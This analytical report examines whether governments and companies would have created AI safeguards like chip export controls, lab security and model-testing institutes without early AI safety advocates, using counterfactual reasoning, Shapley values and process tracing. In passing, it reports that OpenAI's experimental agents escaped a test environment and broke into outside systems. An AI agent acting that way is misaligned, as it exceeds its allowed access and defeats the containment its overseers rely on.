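# Would mainstream institutions have filled AI safety gaps without early advocates?

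## What does it mean to say a gap would have been filled anyway?

In the 2010s a small number of researchers and donors began to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that almost nobody was preparing for it. Several of the safeguards they called for now exist, at least in part. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, AI companies guard their models against theft, and public bodies test new models for dangerous abilities. People disagree about how much the early advocates contributed to this, because the governments and companies that acted had ordinary reasons of their own to want the same things.

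In this report, a gap is a safeguard that safe AI development seems to need but that no institution yet provides. Early advocates are the researchers, funders and organisations that called for a safeguard out of concern about advanced AI, before that safeguard was official policy or normal company practice. Mainstream institutions are governments, security agencies, legislatures, established think tanks and companies that act for their usual reasons. Such an institution has an independent motive if it would have had a reason to fill the gap even without early advocates. Examples include military rivalry and a company's wish to protect its trade secrets.

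Gaps can arise even when safeguards are useful. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large philanthropic funder, argues that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on safety and security. The rewards of a more capable system come quickly and go to the company that builds it, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on other people. This argument is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. A company may lose little if its model harms outsiders by helping a stranger build a weapon, but theft of the model hurts the company directly. A company can therefore have a strong independent motive to guard its models and a weak one to test them.

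### Who the early advocates were

The oldest strand is AI safety research, the study of how to keep very capable AI systems from acting against human interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Many of the people who followed came from effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two other Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement compares causes by how much good a given sum will do. Malaria and the treatment of farm animals were early priorities, but some members came to think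 an AI catastrophe might matter more than either. Many of them took jobs at the leading AI companies.

Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their philanthropic organisation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving. By its own account, it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" beginning in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

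These circles overlap but are not the same. Olvera (2026) points out in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic, have never identified as effective altruists, though Scribner cites reporting of deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders.

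### Three safeguards

In October 2022 the US government imposed export controls on advanced AI chips, requiring companies to get a licence to sell them to China. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank founded in 2019 with Open Philanthropy money, had studied and recommended controls on chip technology. Defence officials also wanted to hold back China's military, for reasons unrelated to runaway AI.

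The second case is lab security, which means protecting an AI company's research and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so early advocates urged companies to defend them against spies, and companies had a commercial interest in doing so.

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Early advocates had asked for this kind of government testing. The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, now does work that security agencies value for their own reasons.

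### Four meanings of "anyway"

People who say a gap would have been filled anyway may be making any of four claims, illustrated here with model testing.

| Without the early advocates | What that would look like | What the advocates added |
|---|---|---|
| The same action at the same time | Britain still opens its institute in November 2023 | Nothing |
| The same action later | The institute opens in 2026, after a frightening incident | The years in between |
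| An action under the same name, but weaker or with another aim | An "AI safety institute" opens and works on deepfakes | The difference in what the institute does |
| No action | No public body tests models | The whole safeguard |

The last column shows the advocates' counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. "Later" can mean a short delay or a long one. A delay of three months hardly matters, but a test that begins after the model it should have caught is already in use may be no more useful than no test.

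Evidence about motives cannot settle which claim is true. A government with a strong independent motive will probably act at some point, but the motive alone does not determine when, and it gives only a rough idea of what form the action will take. Much of the argument over early advocacy goes wrong by concluding that advocates made no difference because an institution had its own reasons to act, or that they made all the difference because they spoke first.

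### The argument over Matthews's essay

Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) is useful evidence for the advocates because he started as a critic. He attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, was surprised to find that AI risk dominated it, and wrote an article for Vox warning that speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing the movement away from the world's poor. He now says he was obviously wrong. He had been sceptical partly because he expected that, if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of them were, which reassured him at the time. He now takes their inaction as a sign that these institutions forecast badly or have little incentive to try.

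Matthews's point counts against "the same action at the same time" wherever the action took years of preparation, but "the same action later" remains possible. An institution that fails to foresee a danger can still react once the danger is visible, and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nobody needed unusual foresight to take an interest in AI. Predicting an event accurately is also different from influencing it. Matthews praises a 2024 projection by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. That was close to the real figure, which was heading for $650 billion or more, but the money would presumably have been invested whether or not anyone had predicted it.

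A commenter replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum addressed this weakness. The commenter, who admitted knowing little about safety researchers' work, agreed that the researchers had been right about the pace of AI but doubted that they had changed much. Films had been spreading the idea of dangerous thinking machines since the 1960s, so the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI once language models improved. Companies that want to sell a reliable product have reason to study how models misbehave (whether this includes interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is disputed). And Australia's government might have moved towards an AI safety institute without any lobbying, since its public statements focus on deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

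The Australian example supports a different conclusion from the commenter's. If ministers cared about deepfakes and jobs, their own motives would have led them to create an institute to work on those issues. This is the claim that government would have taken an action with the same name but a different aim. The advocates could still have contributed a lot if such an institute goes on to test for catastrophic risks.

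One defender of the movement answered with a list that included better-staffed government institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes for new researchers. The defender said that some of this would not have happened otherwise, and conceded that some would have, but argued that it was better for it to happen earlier. Another reader objected that the list did not answer the criticism. The objection is fair, because a list of achievements does not show what would have happened without them. The point about timing does answer the criticism, because there the defender drops the claim that nothing would have happened and argues that a speed-up, the time by which the advocates brought an action forward, is worth having in itself.

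On LessWrong, a forum where many early advocates write, a similar exchange concerned the quality of the work others would have done. The pseudonymous evalu could easily imagine other people taking up AI safety, but expected that they would have drifted into unproductive work, chasing whatever ideas spread best and avoiding quarrels with allies. One reply suspected that the field would have shrunk to product safety, which means getting a system to follow instructions, with little thought for what a much more capable system might do. Another warned that subcultures commonly think themselves specially virtuous in this way, and that members should discount the feeling. A response to that warning argued that most groups with a stated purpose do end up advancing it, so a general discount cannot replace examining individual cases.

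Sceptics mostly argue that institutions would have filled the gaps later, but write as if they had shown that this would have happened at the same time. Careful advocates argue that early work filled the gaps sooner or with a different aim. Funders go further. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, said that infrastructure like Redwood Research, a safety organisation it helped to start, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". In the same answer he described philanthropy as building expertise before governments are ready to regulate. His first remark is about whether one organisation would exist at all, while his second is about delay in a job that somebody else might eventually do. Both may be true, but the first doesn't show that the job would have stayed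 undone.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Berger has an interest in the answer, as do most people who give one. The announcement in which Coefficient Giving claimed to have jumpstarted the field also invited new donors with more than $250,000 a year to give. Matthews works there, as his essay discloses. His argument could still be right, and people don't usually flatter an employer by admitting a public mistake, but he is no longer an outside observer.

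The movement's enemies also have a motive to exaggerate its power. In September 2026 several Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name, and David Sacks, an adviser to the president, placed groups with links to it in what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini reads these attacks as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. A poll she cites found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Another critic, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), promises readers of *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* an account of how effective altruism "is taking over the world".

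Critics' claims about the movement's influence should face the same test as its admirers' claims. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, examines an open letter of July 28, 2026, in which some 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, and Wang links their leaders and funders to effective altruism through old jobs, forum accounts and donations. These links show that advocates were present, but Wang makes the same mistake as the movement's admirers by treating presence as influence. An alarming event can move politicians and engineers without a network behind it. A week before the letter, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Within two days of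 that disclosure, a congressman had introduced a bill and named the incident as his reason.

The defender who replied under Matthews's essay, however, said that effective altruism has such a bad name in many places that it can be better if nobody credits it with a success. Where that is so, advocates will have kept their names off their work, and their absence from the public record is weak evidence that they weren't involved.

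### Money and blame

Large sums depend on the answer. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 and plans to "help fill the most important gaps we see". It was on course to give $2 billion in 2026. Smith reports an estimate that if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned, the sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth, which would provide close to $40 billion a year if donors spent a tenth of it annually.

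Coefficient Giving chooses causes partly by neglectedness, which it measures by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts. Because this measures only the present, it doesn't distinguish a gap that a security agency will fill next year from one that no powerful institution will ever want to fill. Money spent on the first buys one extra year of the safeguard, while the same money buys far more if spent on the second. Looking for gaps that nobody has taken on is worth the time and cost only for people who can tell these two kinds apart, at least roughly.

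Doing work sooner can be valuable even if others would eventually have done it, provided the early years turn out to matter. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI brought it in to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in. A government team that reached the same skill in 2028 would have been too late to help. OpenAI could perhaps have hired a commercial security firm instead, so the value of having Redwood ready depends on what it could do that such a firm could not.

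Counterfactual reasoning applies to blame as well as credit. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that people who feared advanced AI helped to build it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists by this account, co-invented a method for training models on human judgements of their answers. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Others in the movement worked out early how predictably models improve with size, which made huge training runs a safer investment. But henryaj admits that perhaps all this would have happened anyway. An advocate who uses that argument to escape blame for the AI race cannot reject it when a critic uses it to deny credit for the safeguards. Similarly, if the chip controls prove harmful, say by pushing China to build a rival chip industry sooner, a purely counterfactual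 account gives advocates as large a share of the harm as the share of the policy they claim. Other methods of dividing credit treat joint causes differently.

### People on both sides of the line

Early advocates and mainstream institutions often overlapped, although all of this treats them as separate. Jason Matheny, for example, worked on catastrophic risks and also held senior government posts. CSET was a university think tank funded by an advocate. Anthropic is a company with commercial motives, but many of its first employees joined because they feared what AI might become. Berger counts this overlap as a benefit of his grants, since regulators could later hire the kind of experts they support. A regulator that hired them might then fill a gap for what appear to be its usual reasons.

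For such people, the meaning of "what would have happened without the advocates?" depends on what we imagine removing. If we remove the person, another official holds the post, with different skills and contacts. If we remove only the person's concern about advanced AI, the same capable official is still there, and the remaining reason to act is rivalry with China or the protection of secrets. The second version is closer to the dispute about independent motives, but it is harder to test because appointment records show who held a post and seldom show which of several reasons led them to act.

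## How is credit divided when several actors had reasons to act?

The usual measure of an actor's contribution is its counterfactual impact. MacAskill recommends this measure in a passage from *Doing Good Better* that opens Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. The measure works well for one person acting alone but gives odd results when several actors had reasons to do the same thing, as is normal with AI safeguards.

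Suppose a safeguard can give at most seven years of protection before new technology makes it useless. Early advocates (A) and the national-security establishment (N) both want it, and either could put it in place at once without the other. Removing either actor would change nothing, because the other would still act. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, and neither seems responsible for the seven years of protection. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes were each enough to bring about the result.

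Now suppose A had the only workable design and N had the only legal power to impose it. The safeguard requires both, so each has an impact of seven years. Adding their impacts gives fourteen years of protection, although only seven exist.

The claim to fourteen years is less absurd than it looks. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending counterfactual reasoning, gives the example of a debate with three judges, two of whom vote for the winner. The victory depended on each of those two votes and on the winner taking part, so three people each made the whole difference to it. A counterfactual describes what would have changed if one thing had been different, so the differences made by several people need not add up to the total.

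The zeros do more harm, because people take them to mean that the actor did nothing. Manheim gives the example of the three Western Covid vaccines (AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna) that regulators authorised in December 2020. In hindsight each looks almost superfluous because the other two worked, but nobody knew they would when the work began. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, which could easily justify the expense. An advocate who started work on a safeguard years before any government showed interest was in a similar position. If it later turns out that the government would have acted in time, the advocate's impact was zero, but the decision to start may still have been good.

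### Causing what would have happened anyway

Most philosophers who study causation reject the common argument that advocates did not cause an action if it would have happened anyway. They include Lewis, who did the most to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. In *Causation* (1973), he defined one event as depending on another if it would not have occurred without the other. He held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

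In cases of preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard illustration, in which two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees her pull the trigger and doesn't fire. If she had not fired, the second assassin would have, and the dictator would have died anyway, but the first assassin clearly killed him.

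Lewis explained the difference between the two assassins by breaking the story into steps. Once the bullet is in the air, the other assassin has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet depends on the woman who fired it, so a chain of dependence connects her to the death, but no such chain connects the man who stood down. A policy can come about in the same way. An outside researcher drafts a rule, an agency adopts the draft, and officials who had meant to write their own turn to other work. By then the rule depends on the draft, and the draft depended on the researcher. The researcher helped to cause the rule even if the officials would have finished a similar one a year later.

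Strict overdetermination occurs when two assassins fire and their bullets strike at the same moment. Lewis refused to use such cases as tests because he had no firm opinion about them. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other authors do treat them as causation without dependence. Lewis later allowed, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), that one might call each shot a cause, or call only the combination a cause. The second option suits advocates and officials who pushed for the same thing at the same moment. It also resembles Derek Parfit's view that the effects of a single act are not all that matters morally. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, by Petersson, explains that Parfit relied mainly on cases in which a set of acts overdetermines a harm.

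Lewis changed his theory to handle a harder kind of preemption. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock is still in flight when the bottle breaks, so the breaking never depends on Suzy's rock alone. But the time of the breaking does depend on her throw. Lewis adopted the philosopher L. A. Paul's proposal that an event depends on a cause if, without the cause, it would not have happened or would have happened later. He then widened it to cover any change in whether, when or how the event happens, so speeding up an event counts as a way of causing it.

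Changing when an event happens may not count as causing it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. A critic could likewise say that advocates who brought a law forward by a month caused its date but had no part in the law. The choice of words matters little, since either way the value of the advocates' work is the value of having the law a month earlier.

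Lewis also describes a case that should worry the advocates. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders but obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's. Similarly, a government may do exactly what a think tank recommended soon after the recommendation is published, even though its ministers were listening only to their generals.

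An actor can cause a result without making much difference to it. If an assassin fires while her partner stands ready to do the same, she causes the death but changes very little. Similarly, a critic who shows that mainstream institutions would have acted at the same time and in the same way has shown that the advocates' work made little difference, but not whether it caused the result. Advocates who trace a policy back to their own memo still have to show that the policy would otherwise have been later or worse.

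### Shapley values

If counterfactual impacts don't add up to the total, perhaps another measure can. The best known comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has become a central concept in the theory of cooperative games. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a version that is easy to calculate. Let the actors join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Credit each with whatever its arrival adds to what those already present could achieve. An actor's Shapley value is the average of these additions over all the orders:

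Shapley value of actor i = average over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here P is the group that has arrived before i, and v is what a group can achieve without anyone else.

Two actors can arrive in only two orders. Suppose N would have acted without the advocates (A), but two years later. N alone then gives five years of protection, A alone gives none, and together they give seven. If A arrives first, it adds nothing and N adds seven. If N arrives first, it adds five and A adds two. Averaged over both orders, A adds one year and N adds six.

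| Situation | A alone | N alone | Together | Counterfactual impact (A, N) | Shapley value (A, N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either could do it alone | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 and 0 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| Neither could do it alone | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 and 7 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| N would do it alone, two years late | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 and 7 | 1 and 6 |

The Shapley values add up to seven in every row. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, thinks this makes them the better measure for charitable work. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit, which seems right. It also does not depend on who acted last. If a government builds clinics and a charity then reminds parents to use them, the charity cannot claim every extra vaccination just because the clinics were already there. Sempere applies the same reasoning to blame, imagining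 ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, when the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway. The Shapley value still assigns each a tenth of the blame, which rules out the excuse that henryaj offered to the advocates who may have helped start the AI race.

Sempere's main argument is that donors who each try to maximize their counterfactual impact may coordinate badly. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so they may choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Shapley values split the credit for the joint project, giving each donor 7.5, compared with 10 for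 a separate project. Donors who maximized Shapley value would therefore choose the separate projects.

The method has a weakness that matters a good deal for this subject, which is that an actor's credit depends on how the other actors are counted. In Sempere's vaccination example, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. If the government is counted as one actor, the charity gets credit for 250,000. If it is counted as ten departments, all of them necessary, the charity's credit drops to about 45,000, even though the events are the same.

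The same thing happens to A and N. If N would have acted two years late, the advocates get one year of credit. Splitting N into ten agencies that all had to agree cuts the advocates' share of the two years from a half to one eleventh, or about 0.18 years. Leaving N whole and splitting the advocates into ten funders and researchers, all of them necessary, raises their combined credit to about 1.82 years. An advocate or a critic can therefore change the answer tenfold by choosing how to group the actors. The advocates' counterfactual impact as a group is two years under any of these groupings.

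### Credit and decisions

The table also shows the same Shapley values when either actor could do the job alone and when both were needed. The difference matters greatly to someone deciding where to send money, because only in the second case would the job not have been done without the advocates. In the first, they could have spent their time on something else without changing the result.

This is why several of Sempere's and Manheim's readers replied that Shapley values assign credit and should not guide decisions. One commenter on Manheim's post warned that an actor who tried to maximise its own Shapley value might do entirely redundant work. The figures above support this warning. Suppose N is going to act immediately, and A can either duplicate N's work or provide another safeguard, worth three years, that nobody else will provide. A's Shapley value would be 3.5 years for duplicating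 N's work and 3 years for providing the other safeguard. A funder that went by credit would choose duplication, and the world would lose three years of protection. Manheim conceded the point in the discussion and edited the post.

Defenders of the Shapley value can solve this by treating N's decision as background if it is already fixed, and counting only actors whose choices are still open. But that leaves only A, and the Shapley value of a single actor is its counterfactual impact.

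Some objections to dividing credit do not apply to the Shapley value. In *Dilemmas*, Carter retells a puzzle of Parfit's in which four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If that rescuer divides the hundred lives equally, joining counts as saving only 25, so the rescuer saves the fifty and leaves the miners to die. This is a decisive objection to equal shares. The Shapley value, however, takes account of what each person could do alone, and credits this rescuer with 62.5 lives for joining, which is more than fifty.

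Careful counterfactual reasoning can also solve the problem of Sempere's two donors. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that such puzzles disappear once each person asks what the others would do. If one donor will give to the joint project whatever happens, the other should join, because joining adds 15 units and the alternative adds 10. If both would switch together, switching produces 20 units. The donors lack knowledge of each other's plans, but they can usually get it by talking.

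Manheim's remaining worry is harder to dismiss, because a large funder makes similar decisions every year and other institutions watch what it does. If advocates always pay for model testing, a government may learn to leave it to them. But both may wait if advocates always hold back because a government might pay. In either case, what N would do without A depends partly on what A has done in the past. Even when N would certainly have provided a safeguard, A's providing it may be worth something if N's staff do other useful work instead.

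Counterfactual impact is the right quantity for a funder choosing what to do next, although it is hard to estimate. Shapley values are better suited to awarding prizes, assigning blame and writing history, provided everyone can agree on who the actors were.

### The value of acting sooner

The cases so far assume that we know what N would have done and when. Nobody does, so the counterfactual has to be a matter of probabilities. For a gap that somebody would probably have filled at some point, the value of having named it early is

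value = ∫ b(t) × [P(filled by t, gap named early) − P(filled by t, not named)] dt

Here b(t) is the benefit per year of having the safeguard in place at time t. The bracketed term is the extra chance that it is in place by then because somebody named the gap early. The integral adds up their product over time. Estimating these probabilities requires evidence, but the arithmetic alone rules out some common claims.

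Suppose that without advocacy a government acts at a steady rate of 1/5 per year. The average wait is then five years, and the chance that it has acted by year t is 1 − e^(−t/5). If advocacy raises the rate to 1/3, the average wait falls to three years. Advocacy then adds an average of two years of protection, provided the safeguard stays equally useful forever.

But suppose that only the next four years matter, because after that the danger has passed or the technology has outgrown the safeguard. The advocates then raise the chance that the government acts in time from 55% to 74%, and the expected time under protection from about 1.25 years to about 1.79, a gain of only 0.54 years. The rest of the two-year average saving falls outside the window, because in many possible histories the advocates shorten a wait that still lasts more than four years, such as from nine years to six.

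| Years that matter | Expected gain in protected time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 years |
| 4 | 0.54 years |
| 10 | 1.43 years |
| No limit | 2 years |

Modest speed-ups are therefore worth less than people who expect dangerous AI very soon might suppose, unless the benefit in each of those years is correspondingly large. Their value also depends on the shape of b(t). If the only danger is a single event at the end of the fourth year, such as an attempt to steal a particular model, protection before that date has no value in itself, and the advocates' contribution is the 19-point rise in the chance that the safeguard is ready by then.

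The formula measures how much advocacy improved the odds of an outcome, not whether it caused the outcome. Lewis illustrates the difference with two terrorists who plant unreliable bombs on two flights. One bomb goes off, and a newspaper runs a headline about an airline bombing. The other bomb made that headline more likely, since it too might have exploded, but it did not help cause it. Advocates can likewise raise the yearly chance of a government rule but have no part in the process that eventually produces it. Their work would still have been worth funding at the time, though it would not belong in a history of how the rule came about.

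### Earlier, and better or worse

So far the early safeguard and the late one have been equally good, which is unlikely. People who have studied a problem for years may design a better rule than officials working in the weeks after a scandal. They may also design a worse one, because they had to guess at a technology that did not yet exist. To allow for this, multiply each probability by a quality factor, the share of the full benefit that the safeguard delivers:

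value = ∫ b(t) × [q₁ × P(filled by t, gap named early) − q₀ × P(filled by t, not named)] dt

In the four-year example, if the version that would have come without advocacy has a quality of 1 and the advocates' version is a quarter better, the gain rises from 0.54 years to 0.99. A moderate improvement in design therefore adds nearly as much as the whole speed-up. If the advocates' version is only 70% as good, the gain disappears, and below 70% they have made things worse even though the safeguard arrived sooner. A badly designed rule can also do harm while it is in force, in which case its quality is negative and every year of speed-up adds to the damage.

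The quality factor matters most in cases like the AI safety institute that works on deepfakes. Suppose that without advocates such an institute would have delivered a fifth of the possible protection against catastrophic risks, and that with them it delivers all of it. The gain over the same four years is then about 1.54 years of full protection. Opening the institute sooner would have supplied only about 0.11 of that, and the rest comes from changing its work.

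## What evidence can separate speeding an action up from merely coming first?

Suppose a researcher proposes a rule in 2019 and a government adopts it in 2022. The dates alone do not show whether the proposal sped up adoption or only came first. Nobody can rerun those years without the researcher, but people can search the case for evidence that would exist only if the proposal had sped up adoption. They can also look at many similar cases to see how long governments take when an early push fails.

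### Four tests for a single case

In political science, process tracing is the close study of a single case. The researcher writes down the rival explanations of an event, works out which documents, dates and testimony each one predicts, and looks for them. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the resulting tests into four kinds, according to whether an explanation must pass the test to be true and whether passing is enough to show that it is true.

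| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example: "the advocates brought this AI rule forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | An official who wrote the rule used to work for an advocate |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The advocates' proposal is older than the government's decision |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | A memo says that officials moved the date because of the proposal |
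| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | Complete internal records show why officials chose the date |

Personal ties are usually weak evidence that advocates sped an action up. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes Ben Buchanan, who worked at CSET before he advised the Biden White House on AI. He said in his defence that he had answered only to the president and senior staff, and that Trump had also brought in AI experts under the law used to hire Buchanan. His background makes it a little more likely that advocates' ideas reached the White House, but the White House may have hired him because it already wanted his expertise.

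A hoop test can rule out a claim that is too broad. In a Federal Register (2018) notice dated November 19, the Commerce Department asked the public how to identify emerging technologies essential to national security that existing export controls might miss. Congress had ordered this work in a law passed that year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2018) observed that the notice's categories largely matched those in a 2018 report on China by DIUx, a Pentagon unit that works with technology companies. CSET did not open until 2019, so it cannot have given Washington the idea of extending export controls to new technologies. But the department was only asking for comments in 2018, so CSET could still have influenced which products the 2022 chip rules covered or when they were issued.

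The think tank RAND contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023. In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), a critic of the order told Jason Matheny, who by then ran RAND, that he had openly admitted RAND's help in drafting it. A RAND spokesperson had described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico had reported a larger role. Matheny's admission is close to a smoking gun for RAND's contribution, but it is only a straw in the wind for the claim that the order would have come later without RAND, since a White House that has decided to issue an order will ask somebody for help with it.

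A doubly decisive test of timing would need evidence such as Commerce Department files containing a finished chip rule scheduled for 2024 and a note moving it to October 2022 because of a CSET report. That would rule out both the claim that CSET made no difference and the claim that the rule would never have existed without it. Collier warns that single tests of this strength are rare in social science. Researchers more often reach the same result by combining weaker tests until they have eliminated every explanation but one.

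The strength of a piece of evidence depends on what else the researcher believes. Collier's running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife shows that he meant to injure the horse if hardly anyone would carry one, but it only raises suspicion if it is merely an odd thing to carry. Similarly, if a think tank proposes a limit on computing power and a regulation later contains the same number, the match is strong evidence of copying when the number is unusual and appears nowhere else, but not when it is a round number that any engineer might have picked.

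In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorsed two improvements to the method. Sherry Zaks had pointed out that competing explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Defence officials' independent motive, for instance, is compatible with influence by the advocates. The other improvement was to replace the four boxes with probabilities. In its simplest form this is Bayes's rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | speed-up) / P(evidence | merely first)

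Suppose the odds of a speed-up start at one to three, or 25%, and that a career link is twice as likely if the advocates sped the rule up as if they merely came first. Finding that link raises the odds to two to three, or 40%. Four independent pieces of evidence of that strength, including the first, would raise the original odds to sixteen to three, or 84%. But a shared employer, a grant, a friendship and an old forum account may all reflect the fact that two people belong to the same circle, and counting them as four independent pieces would then make someone far too confident in a speed-up.

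### Traces worth looking for

Shared wording is most useful as evidence of copying when it includes something peculiar, such as an unusual definition or a mistake, because two groups are unlikely to produce the same oddity separately. Even then, the advocates may have copied the government. Advocates who talk to officials often learn what a government is planning, and can publish it as their own recommendation before the government announces it. So the dates of private meetings and drafts matter more than the date of publication.

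Advocates who drafted a text almost certainly affected its details, but they may have had no effect on its timing if a minister had already set a deadline and only needed someone to write the text. Judging their effect on timing requires knowing who asked for the draft and whether the work had a deadline before the advocates arrived.

Earlier official drafts are the best evidence against crediting the advocates, because they show what an institution was doing for its own reasons. They also show how far it had got. A request for comments may lead nowhere for years, while a rule that lawyers have cleared will probably come out within months. If versions survive from before and after the advocates intervened, comparing them can show what changed.

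A sudden shock may explain why everyone moves at once. In spring 2026 the White House considered requiring government tests of AI models before release. The campaign group Encode noted that the news came while officials were meeting technology companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed them. If officials who had ignored years of advocacy changed course within weeks of such an event, the event probably determined when they acted, but not necessarily what they proposed.

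Governments that the advocates never reached offer something like a control group. If ten of them set up similar testing bodies at about the same time as Britain, the advocates in London probably made little difference to when Britain set up its own. The comparison is fair only if those governments faced similar pressures and did not copy Britain. Governments often copy one another, so the advocates may have influenced some of them indirectly through Britain's example.

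All this evidence has gaps. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that researchers who cannot find one link in a causal chain may conclude that there was no influence, when the lobbying took place in private. Influence early in the process is particularly easy to miss. If a group shapes a proposal before it is published, it has no reason to lobby afterwards, so anyone who studies only the later debate will find it doing nothing. A group may also have worked to prevent a worse rule, in which case the final text can look like a defeat.

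Dür also describes a well-known study that credits a club of European industrialists with helping to pass the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that led to the single market. The study pointed to the club's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the closeness in time between the two. This evidence is useful, but it would look much the same if the leaders had already wanted a single market and had welcomed support from business. The case for the influence of early AI safety advocates often rests on the same three kinds of evidence.

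### Memory, selection and interested witnesses

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but people remember their own past reasoning poorly. Dür lists known failings of memory, including reading present knowledge back into the past and joining unconnected events into a story. An official who backed chip controls in 2022 may sincerely remember having worried about chips since 2017, and a sceptic who ignored AI before ChatGPT may sincerely remember that everyone could see it coming. Dated forecasts, budgets and minutes are better evidence because nobody can revise them to fit later events.

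Witnesses also have reasons to give misleading accounts. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt observed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing any law that succeeds. Officials tend to insist that no outsider influenced them. Groups can also have an incentive to play down their role, as they do where effective altruism has a bad reputation. Dür found that in disputes over European trade policy, campaigning organisations and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power.

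Testimony is therefore most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. An advocate who admits that the ministry already had a draft is more believable than one who claims to have started everything. An official who credits an outsider for a popular rule is similarly believable. Matheny's admission did not go against his interest when he made it, because a think tank gains prestige from helping the president. The spokesperson gave a more modest account after the work had become controversial, when RAND had a reason to minimise its role.

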